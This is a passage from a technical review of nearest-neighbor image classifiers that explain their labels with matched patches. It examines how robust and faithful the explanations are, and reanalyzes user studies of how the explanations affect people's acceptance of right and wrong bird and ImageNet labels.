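| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, retrained | 8.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, retrained | 1.7 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, retrained | 0.1 | 82.6 | 81.5 |

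Match strength is a better measure of the receptive-field problem than accuracy. Accuracy can also fall because the search damaged other parts of the bird that the classifier matched to other prototypes, which would not mean the box was wrong. But match strengths are hard to compare across networks that calculate similarity differently. ProtoPNet uses the logarithm of a ratio that rises steeply when two embeddings are close. If the distance between them grows from 0.1 to 0.2, its score falls by a quarter, from about 2.40 to 1.79. Part of ProtoPNet's 23.7% drop may come from this formula.

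TesNet measures similarity by projecting the patch embedding onto the prototype. Sacha and colleagues retrained it without the training terms that distinguish it from ProtoPNet, and it stayed about as robust, so they suspect the similarity measure explains its robustness. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr use cosine similarity, which is closer to TesNet's measure than to ProtoPNet's, so their pair similarities may shift by a few percent rather than a quarter.

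Small shifts in score can still change the ranking. If five pairs have a similarity of 0.8 each, CHM-Corr's score is 4.0, and a 3.4% drop lowers it by 0.14. The scores of the 20th and 21st candidates, only one of which gets a vote, could easily differ by less than that. But a change in the query's background affects its scores against all 50 candidates, and an equal drop in all of them leaves the order unchanged.

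The search also looked for the most harmful pixels it could find, so its results show how much the surroundings can influence a match but probably overstate their influence in ordinary photographs.

Sacha and colleagues used two methods to reduce the effect. One covers random rectangles of the training photographs with noise or gray. The other passes each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the matched region masked, and penalizes any change in the match. This second pass adds about 40% to the training time. On a dataset of cars, random covering alone did not reduce the fall in ProtoPNet's match strength, which was still 28.3%, but the two methods together cut it to 1.3%. Retraining ResNet-50 with these methods would be a natural way to make the boxes of EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr more trustworthy.

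### Patches that look alike only to the network

A match can also mislead even when the network uses exactly the pixels in the box, because the network may find two patches similar for reasons no person would notice. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet for this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They argue that its explanations make sense to people only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They found patches that looked similar to the network but not to people, and the reverse.

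In one experiment, researchers took bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and in which it matched, for example, the bird's head to a prototype of a head. They then added noise to the relevant patches that was too faint for people to see, changing each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Afterwards the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head. It still classified all the altered photographs correctly.

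The explanation moved from the head to the stomach while the prediction stayed the same, so a user could not have told from the label that anything was wrong. The same can happen with a neighbor vote, since a label with 16 votes can still win after many matches change.

In the other experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species as JPEG files at 20% quality, left the other 100 species untouched, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. When they tested it on photographs of the compressed species without the added compression, accuracy and the similarities to the matching prototypes dropped sharply. The network had partly learned to recognize the species by the compression, although its explanations highlighted heads and wings.

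This result is the more worrying one for nearest-neighbor classifiers. People who collect labeled images often gather each class from a different source, such as one hospital or one photographer. Two patches could then match because the same camera took them, but the boxes would look sensible to a user because both might contain the same organ or wing. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the gap more serious in medical imaging than in bird photographs, where people can easily spot an absurd match.

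The noise experiment should in principle carry over to EMD-Corr, because it exploits the embeddings and not anything specific to prototypes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that such weaknesses come from a severe mismatch between machine and human perception, and that they will persist until the range of inputs a network treats as the same thing is as limited as it is for people. On that view, a better matching rule would not remove them. Moving one match is easier in ProtoPNet, though, because it keeps only the best position for each prototype. To replace EMD-Corr's explanation, the noise would have to redirect several pairs in several neighbors at once.

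The JPEG experiment is harder to apply to EMD-Corr, because it trained the network on photographs whose compression was related to their class. EMD-Corr uses networks trained on ImageNet or iNaturalist, where compression is probably less related to the class. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, adversarial training and varied training images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

### Current scores for prototype explanations

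Researchers now routinely score part-prototype explanations. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) reviews two widely used measures, consistency and stability, and *OPAL* (2026) applies both to a new part-prototype network. Consistency is high if a prototype lands on the same body part in different test photographs of its class, and stability is high if perturbing the image doesn't move the prototype off that part. Both measures need photographs with marked body parts. Only one of the five datasets in *OPAL*, CUB, has them, so the paper warns against generalizing from its favorable results.

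Both scores would be easy to adapt. A researcher could use CUB's marked body parts to check whether the two patches in each EMD-Corr pair contain the same part, with and without added noise. This would test whether the matches make sense to people and are robust, but not whether they determine the label. A beak matched to a beak would count as a success even if the match had no effect on the label. Water matched to water would count as a failure, even if that match determined whether the bird was labeled a gull or a sparrow.

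*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) proposes ProtoScore, a framework that includes a measure closer to faithfulness. It measures how well the model's output for an input agrees with its output for the prototype that explains it. This would be a weak test for a neighbor classifier because the displayed neighbors already carry the winning label. Most of them would probably get the same prediction as the query whether or not the marked patches mattered, so plain kNN would pass as easily as EMD-Corr.

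The paper also requires that two models with the same outputs receive the same explanations, whatever their design. This conflicts with the idea of faithfulness behind EMD-Corr. If EMD-Corr and kNN gave the same label to every photograph, their computations would still differ, so explanations of how each reached its label should differ too.

### Tests that would settle the question

Four experiments would show whether the displayed patches drive the prediction. Each would count the photographs whose labels change, because two versions of a classifier can have the same accuracy and still label many photographs differently.

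The simplest experiment covers the displayed patches of the query and checks whether the label changes. But each of the five neighbors can match different parts of the query, so up to 25 query patches can be displayed, more than half of the picture, and covering them all would ruin most photographs. A better version would cover the five query patches that appear most often in the displayed pairs, then cover five random patches in the same photograph for comparison. On CUB, the random patches should come from inside the box around the bird, since covering any part of the bird may change the label. If covering the displayed patches changes no more labels than covering random ones, the displayed patches explain little of the prediction.

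The experimenter should run this test once with the original shortlist and once with a new search. The first run isolates the effect on the patch comparison, and the second also includes the effect on whole-image similarity.

The opposite test keeps only the displayed patches. Rathore and Tadepalli applied this idea to ordinary classifiers such as ResNet-50. They looked for the smallest sets of image segments that kept at least 90% of the class's original score when everything else was blurred. A photograph often had several such sets, which complicates the erasing test, because a classifier that loses one set can still reach the same label through another. The test could be run on EMD-Corr with the winning class's share of the vote as the score.

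An experimenter could replace the embedding of a displayed query patch, such as the beak, with the beak embedding of another species. If the displayed matches are the real reasons for the prediction, neighbors from that species should rise in the ranking. This is a more specific test than measuring a drop in accuracy, which any damage to the embeddings can cause.

Altering a matched patch may have a smaller effect than expected because another pair can replace the damaged one. Suppose CHM-Corr's five best pairs for a neighbor each have a similarity of 0.8, which gives a sum of 4.0. If swapping the beak lowers one pair to 0.5 and the sixth-best pair has a similarity of 0.75, the sixth pair replaces the damaged one and the sum falls only to 3.95.

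One test would be to make CHM return random points and leave the rest of CHM-Corr unchanged. Accuracy would not fall to chance, because the 50-image shortlist already contains mostly plausible classes. Choosing 20 of those images at random would resemble a noisy version of kNN with 50 neighbors. The test should therefore measure the difference in accuracy between the real matcher and the random one. This difference may be tiny on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where even plain kNN was slightly more accurate than CHM-Corr.

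Sacha and colleagues' method, which changes the surroundings of a patch, would work on the query's displayed patches with little modification. A milder version would replace the background with one from another photograph and leave the displayed boxes unchanged. If the similarities of the five pairs changed a lot, they would depend on more of the image than the boxes show.

Nguyen and colleagues report none of these experiments. They measured how accurate the classifiers were and how well people used the explanations, which gives only indirect evidence. The clearest evidence comes from CUB with the ImageNet embeddings, where EMD-Corr labeled about 320 more photographs correctly than kNN. Both methods use the same shortlist and voting rule, so the patch comparison must have changed at least that many labels. The keypoint experiment also shows that choosing different patches changes some predictions.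 Neither result shows that the pixels inside the displayed boxes caused these changes.

The Adversarial Patch images allow an easy first test, because each photograph exists both with and without its sticker. A researcher could run EMD-Corr on the clean versions, note which query patches it matched, and then sort the altered versions by whether the sticker covers those patches. If the matches are the real reasons for the prediction, covering them should change the label more often than covering other patches on the same object. The sticker also adds toaster features, so the researcher would need to confirm the result with a plain gray disk.

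### Compared with showing whole neighbors

A kNN display has some of the same gaps. It shows at most five of the 20 voters, all from the winning class, and nothing about the training images that the search rejected. It is more complete for each neighbor it shows, because kNN compares whole images and the user sees the whole image.

That completeness makes the display hard to prove wrong, because several different guesses about the cause fit the same neighbors, as with the ibex among the parachutes. Five marked pairs imply a much more specific explanation, in which five regions set this neighbor's rank and the other 44 contributed nothing directly. The claim about the other 44 is probably not quite true, given the weights and the receptive fields, but an experimenter can measure how far from true it is by editing one region at a time.

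Nguyen and colleagues report that both kNN and EMD-Corr mistook a centipede for a lionfish, a striped fish with long spines, and they blame the dominant red color in the background. The neighbors alone would fit another explanation equally well, since a centipede's legs and a lionfish's spines both form rows of thin projections. With EMD-Corr, an engineer can check whether the marked pairs lie on the red background or on the legs. Pairs on the legs would not rule out the color, because those embeddings also respond to the red around them. The engineer would still have to recolor the background and run the classifier again, but the matches can help in choosing which explanation to test first.

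## What people do with matched patches

The user studies of these classifiers test how well people can tell right labels from wrong ones when they see the explanations. None tests whether the explanations are faithful. Marked patches could help people judge a label even if they don't fully show why the classifier chose it, and a full explanation could still fail to help.

### The 2022 user study

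Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay participants online, 354 for ImageNet photographs and 355 for CUB birds. Participants saw each photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. For every classifier, the researchers drew 300 photographs it had labeled correctly and 300 it had labeled wrongly, so guessing would score 50%. Each person judged 30 photographs, all with the same type of display, and on average almost three people judged each photograph.

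About 60 people used each display on each collection:

- ResNet-50's label with no explanation.
- kNN's label with up to five neighbors from the winning class.
- EMD-Corr's or CHM-Corr's label with up to five re-ranked neighbors and boxes around the matched patches.
- The same EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr display without the boxes, which the paper calls EMD-NN and CHM-NN.

Before every question, all participants, including the group with no explanation, saw sample photographs of the predicted class to compare with the photograph being classified. They saw three samples for ImageNet and six for CUB. For ImageNet, a label counted as right if it matched ImageNet-ReaL, a later and more accurate set of labels for the same photographs.

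The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What users saw | ImageNet-ReaL | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation (ResNet-50) | 81.56 | 65.50 |
| kNN neighbors | 75.76 | 64.75 |
| EMD-Corr neighbors, boxes hidden (EMD-NN) | 77.72 | 64.12 |
| EMD-Corr neighbors with boxes | 78.87 | 67.64 |
| CHM-Corr neighbors, boxes hidden (CHM-NN) | 77.56 | 65.72 |
| CHM-Corr neighbors with boxes | 77.23 | 69.72 |

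On ImageNet, people did best with no explanation. EMD-Corr users did significantly better than kNN users. The boxes marking matched patches made no significant difference, adding 1.15 points for EMD-Corr and subtracting 0.33 for CHM-Corr. In one case, ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr both labeled a tow truck as a cab. Everyone who saw no explanation rejected the label, but three of the six people who saw EMD-Corr's neighbors accepted it.

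On birds, the boxes added 3.52 points for EMD-Corr and 4.00 for CHM-Corr. With either classifier, users who saw the boxes did significantly better than every group without them.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why the two collections might differ. It reanalyzes two studies in which an AI advised people about texts. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added little to what they could see for themselves and barely improved their decisions. When people tried to spot deceptive texts, the explanations added useful information, and all three types helped. Matched patches may likewise be more useful for telling two flycatchers apart than for identifying a tow truck, because most people already know what a tow truck looks like but few know how the two birds differ.

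In the comparison with ResNet-50 and kNN, each group judged a different classifier's labels on different photographs, so one group may have had easier mistakes to spot. Comparing the same classifier's neighbors with and without boxes avoids most of this problem.

### More skeptical users

Overall accuracy combines two things, how often people accept right labels and how often they reject wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues give both rates for some groups, and the published totals determine the rest. If users reject a share $R$ of all labels and answer correctly on a share $A$, and half the labels are wrong, then

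$$\text{right labels accepted} = A - R + 0.5, \qquad \text{wrong labels rejected} = A + R - 0.5$$

For birds, this gives the first two columns below, in percent.

| What users saw, CUB | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.78 | 41.22 | 1.05 |
| kNN neighbors | 96.28 | 33.22 | 1.35 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 92.88 | 35.36 | 1.09 |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 84.94 | 50.34 | 1.04 |
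| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 92.66 | 38.78 | 1.17 |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 85.99 | 53.45 | 1.17 |

(Nguyen and colleagues print 89.87 for right labels accepted without an explanation, probably because two digits changed places.)

kNN users trusted the classifier too much and accepted two thirds of its wrong labels. CHM-Corr users caught more than half of the wrong labels, but they also rejected 14% of the right ones. With both classifiers, the boxes raised the rejection of wrong labels by about 15 points and the rejection of right labels by 7 or 8.

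This pattern could mean that boxes help people tell right labels from wrong ones, or only that boxes make people more skeptical of every label. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no judgments, separates the two with the measure

$$d' = z(\text{right labels accepted}) - z(\text{wrong labels accepted})$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. People who accept right and wrong labels equally often have a $d'$ of 0, however trusting they are.

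The boxes didn't raise $d'$. For CHM-Corr it was 1.17 with and without them, and for EMD-Corr it fell slightly, from 1.09 to 1.04. Accuracy still rose because people rejected more labels when they saw the boxes. Half the labels were wrong, but people without boxes accepted about three quarters of all labels. The $d'$ values come from group averages, and each difference has a standard error of at least 0.1, so the boxes may have improved people's judgment a little. kNN users had the highest $d'$, but their result is harder to interpret because they judged a different classifier's labels.

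Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the greater skepticism. One is that re-ranked neighbors are more varied than kNN's, which gives people more chances to notice a mismatch. They support this by measuring how alike the displayed neighbors look, but only for photographs that every kNN user judged wrongly and every CHM-Corr user judged correctly. This selection makes the evidence weak. Variety also can't explain the effect of the boxes, since the groups without boxes saw the same re-ranked neighbors.

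The other explanation is that some boxes land on background or uninformative patches, which makes people doubt the label. This fits the boxes' effect better. When both kNN and CHM-Corr labeled a Sayornis, a type of flycatcher, as an olive-sided flycatcher, all four kNN users accepted the label, while all three CHM-Corr users, whose matches included some background patches, rejected it. The boxes didn't help when CHM-Corr mistook great grey shrikes for loggerhead shrikes. People wrongly accepted that label 20 times with boxes and 19 times without.

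### Neighbors against heatmaps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) introduced the yes-or-no task that the 2022 study adopted. It compared nearest neighbors with heatmaps, which color the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered for the label. All 320 lay users judged labels from the same classifier, a ResNet-34, so the groups are easier to compare than in the 2022 study. The classifier had labeled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. An attack had altered the remaining third so that the classifier mislabeled them.

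| What users saw | ImageNet, % correct | Dogs, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object heatmap | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest neighbors | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, showing neighbors was significantly better than showing GradCAM or the salient-object heatmap. Neighbors also did better than GradCAM in a separate test with 11 AI experts. On dog breeds, showing neighbors was significantly worse than showing only the label and confidence.

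The dog result closely resembles the bird result. On unaltered dog photographs, people who saw neighbors rejected 33.01% of wrong labels, and people who saw only the confidence rejected 41.71%. For birds, the rates were 33.22% with kNN neighbors and 41.22% with no explanation. The nearest photographs from a wrong but similar breed or species look convincing to people who don't know the difference. Nearest-neighbor search makes this worse because it picks the members of the wrong class that most resemble the query.

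The salient-object heatmap is a useful comparison for the boxes because it can't show why the classifier chose a label. A separate network draws it to highlight whatever object stands out, without using the classifier. Its users rejected 46.18% of wrong dog labels, the most of any group, but accepted only 71.17% of right ones, the fewest. The supplement to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* attributes this to the heatmap's poor quality, which made people distrust the labels. People can therefore catch more errors because a marking looks wrong, even if it contains no information about the classifier.

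### Accuracy at real error rates

In practice, far fewer than half of a classifier's labels are wrong. Someone who accepted every label from CHM-Corr would score 50% in the user study but 83.27% on CUB's full test set. If users accept a share $a$ of right labels and reject a share $r$ of wrong ones, and the classifier is right on a share $p$ of photographs, their accuracy at the real error rate is

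$$p\,a + (1 - p)\,r$$

The 2021 supplement used a more detailed version of this formula, with separate rates for photographs of different difficulty. Applying the simple version to the 2022 results gives the following accuracy for each group, in percent.

| What users saw | ImageNet-ReaL | CUB | CUB, if users accepted every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 88.5 | 82.9 | 85.83 |
| kNN neighbors | 88.3 | 87.1 | 85.46 |
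| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 89.0 | 84.2 | 84.98 |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 88.5 | 79.7 | 84.98 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 89.7 | 83.6 | 83.27 |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 88.4 | 80.5 | 83.27 |

The ranking on birds nearly reverses. CHM-Corr users, the best group in the study, score about 80.5%, while users who saw no explanation score 82.9%, or 83.0% using the printed 89.87. Both groups would score higher if they accepted every label. kNN users, who rejected the fewest labels, score highest. On ImageNet, the advantage of seeing no explanation almost disappears, and all six groups score within 1.4 points of each other.

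The calculation assumes that people would accept and reject labels at the same rates as in the study if only about one label in six or seven were wrong. People who rarely see an error would probably trust the labels more, which would move every group closer to accepting everything. Repeating the study with a realistic share of wrong labels would show how large this shift is.

The formula also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong label does more harm than rejecting a right one, CHM-Corr's skeptical users might still be preferable, but the benefit would be small. For 1,000 bird photographs, CHM-Corr makes 167 errors and its users accept 78 of them, while ResNet-50 makes 142 errors and its users accept 83. CHM-Corr's users therefore accept only five fewer wrong labels, and they reject 117 right labels, compared with 88 for ResNet-50's users. CHM-Corr's users catch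 30 more errors than ResNet-50's users do, but CHM-Corr also makes 25 more errors.

If the two classifiers had the same error rate, CHM-Corr's display would be the more accurate choice above an error rate of about 24%. Boxes therefore make more sense where the classifier is often wrong, for example on birds when the embeddings are poorly suited to them.

The 2021 study shows the same reversal for dogs, where neighbors look harmful or helpful depending on how many labels are wrong. On unaltered dog photographs, half of them with wrong labels, people who saw three neighbors scored 56.73% and people who saw only the confidence scored 58.33%. When the supplement's six groups of photographs are weighted by how common each one is, the scores are about 82.9% with neighbors, 76.5% with only the confidence, and 79.8% with GradCAM.

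### Dividing the work between people and the classifier

People don't have to check every label. Nguyen and colleagues estimated what would happen if the system accepted its own label whenever its confidence reached a threshold and people judged the rest. The accuracy of this team is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{team}} = X \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{AI}} + (1 - X) \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{human}}$$

where $X$ is the share of photographs that the system handles. They compared the team with a rule that needs no people, which accepts labels at or above the threshold and rejects those below it. The "rule alone" columns show how often that rule accepts or rejects correctly, which is why they differ from the classifiers' ordinary accuracy.

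| | ImageNet-ReaL, team | ImageNet-ReaL, rule alone | Difference | CUB, team | CUB, rule alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.63 | 86.11 | +2.52 | 87.45 | 87.38 | +0.07 |
| kNN | 87.24 | 85.95 | +1.29 | 86.66 | 87.40 | −0.74 |
| EMD-Corr | 88.02 | 85.91 | +2.11 | 86.86 | 86.88 | −0.02 |
| CHM-Corr | 87.89 | 85.36 | +2.53 | 86.25 | 85.48 | +0.77 |

ResNet-50, which offers no explanation, has the best human-AI team on both collections. On birds, working with people improves CHM-Corr's score the most, but it starts from the lowest score, and its team is still the worst of the four.

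Nguyen and colleagues claim that, on both collections, people and the AI working as a team are more accurate than either alone. On birds, the team beats the rule for only two of the four classifiers, and the average gain is 0.02 points. ResNet-50's gain of 0.07 points may not be real, because the researchers chose the threshold on 1,000 bird photographs and scored the rule on the rest, while their detailed table for the team appears to cover the whole test set. The rule's score on the same photographs, calculated from that table, is 87.6%, slightly above the team's 87.45%.

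A larger problem is that the human part of the estimate comes from the user study, where half the labels were wrong. Among the bird labels below ResNet-50's threshold, only 9% of those that users judged were right (31 of 329), compared with about 39% in the full test set. Nguyen and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference. The published counts don't show how often users judged those 31 labels correctly, so the team's true accuracy could be anywhere from 86.0% to 88.5%. That range is far wider than any of the differences between the teams and the rules on birds.

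The ImageNet gains over the rule are larger and more convincing. The comparison with people alone is not convincing, because it compares a team score at nearly realistic error rates with human scores from a test in which half the labels were wrong. At real error rates, people who judged every ResNet-50 label on ImageNet would score about 88.5%, almost the same as the team's 88.63%. The team's main advantage would then be saving labor, since people would judge only about 12% of the photographs.

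### Letting users choose the patches

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tests whether people judge labels better when they can overrule CHM-Corr's choice of patches. In its interface, CHM-Corr++, users click on the patches that the classifier should compare, see the new label and matches, and can try again as often as they like. They then accept or reject the original label. In one example, CHM-Corr labeled a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only patches of the body, and gave the correct label once a user added the beak.

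The 18 participants were machine learning experts, mostly master's and doctoral students. They made 1,400 decisions in 70 batches of 20. Ordinary CHM-Corr explanations were used in 28 batches and the interactive version in 42. As before, about half the labels were wrong. People in the interactive condition asked for an average of 1.93 new predictions per photograph.

| | Static, % correct | Interactive, % correct |
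|---|---|---|
| All labels | 72.68 | 73.57 |
| Right labels | 85.21 | 86.79 |
| Wrong labels | 60.13 | 59.39 |

The difference of 0.89 points is not significant ($p = 0.749$), but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Scores varied so much between batches that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +6 points, and it would be wider if it accounted for some people completing several batches.

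The classifier's response to people's clicks affected their answers. When its original label was wrong, people rejected it 52.55% of the time if it stayed the same, 62.11% if it changed to another wrong label, and 65.43% if it changed to the right one. When the original label was right, people accepted it 90.80% of the time if it stayed the same but only 75.21% if their clicks changed it. In one case, a user's choice of patches changed the label from the correct "rufous hummingbird" to "Anna's hummingbird".

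People seem to treat a stable label as a sign that it is right. That is reasonable only if wrong labels change more often than right ones. They appear to, since the overall scores imply that more than half of the wrong labels changed, compared with about a quarter of the right ones.

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CUB leaves little room for improvement because most of its birds are centered and easy to see. Choosing different patches also can't help when the right species isn't on the shortlist. For example, CHM-Corr labeled a chipping sparrow as a Baird's sparrow, and a user's clicks on the bird produced three other wrong sparrow species in turn. Interaction might help more with cluttered scenes, where a person can point out an object the classifier has missed.

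### Changing which examples people see

Some of the over-trust comes from showing people only the winning class, with nothing to compare it to. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested PCNN's display, which shows examples from several classes, with 60 lay users. The users judged whether bird labels were correct, and half of the labels were wrong. One group saw five examples from the predicted species, and the other saw one example from each of the five most probable species.

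Accuracy rose from 54.55% among people who saw one species to 64.58% among those who saw five. The five-species group rejected more of the wrong labels (49.31% against 22.28%) but accepted fewer of the right ones (79.78% against 90.99%). Unlike the boxes, the varied examples also raised $d'$, from 0.58 to 0.82, so they may have improved people's judgment as well as making them more skeptical. Part of that increase could be chance, since the groups had only 33 and 27 people.

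The trade-off still matters at real error rates. The classifier in this test is right on 88.59% of bird photographs. At that rate, people who see one species would score about 83% and people who see five would score about 76%, both lower than if they accepted every label.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, kept to the predicted class but chose more typical examples. They asked 98 people who didn't know Kannada digits to judge a network's readings of handwritten ones. Their method finds the regions that matter most for each digit, builds an average image of the digit, and shows the three training images closest to the average in those regions. These examples look less like the query than ordinary nearest neighbors do, so if the network has misread a digit, the difference between the query and the examples is easier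 to see.

People rated how correct each label was on a five-point scale. On average, they rated wrong labels 2.49 with the typical examples and 2.83 with ordinary neighbors, and right labels 4.33 and 4.35. In this test, the typical examples made people more critical of wrong labels but not of right ones. The boxes on birds did not have this effect. Digits are much simpler than birds, though, and the average of many bird photographs in different poses would be a blur. A version for birds could instead show the most typical photographs of the predicted species and mark the patches where the query differs from them.

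It is also unclear whether people notice when the examples themselves are poor. *When more precision is worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw railway scenes that an AI had labeled "dangerous" or "not dangerous", each with five images meant to show what the AI had recognized. They learned from an instruction video that the images could fit the scene well, be too different from it, be too similar to it, or be unsuited to the decision. They then rated how well the AI had done its job.

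A similar experiment could show why the boxes make people more skeptical. One group would see CHM-Corr's real boxes, and another would see the same neighbors with boxes in random places. If random boxes raised the rejection rate for wrong bird labels by the same 15 points, people would be reacting to odd-looking marks, as they seem to have done with the salient-object heatmaps. If only the real boxes did, people would be getting useful information from the matches.
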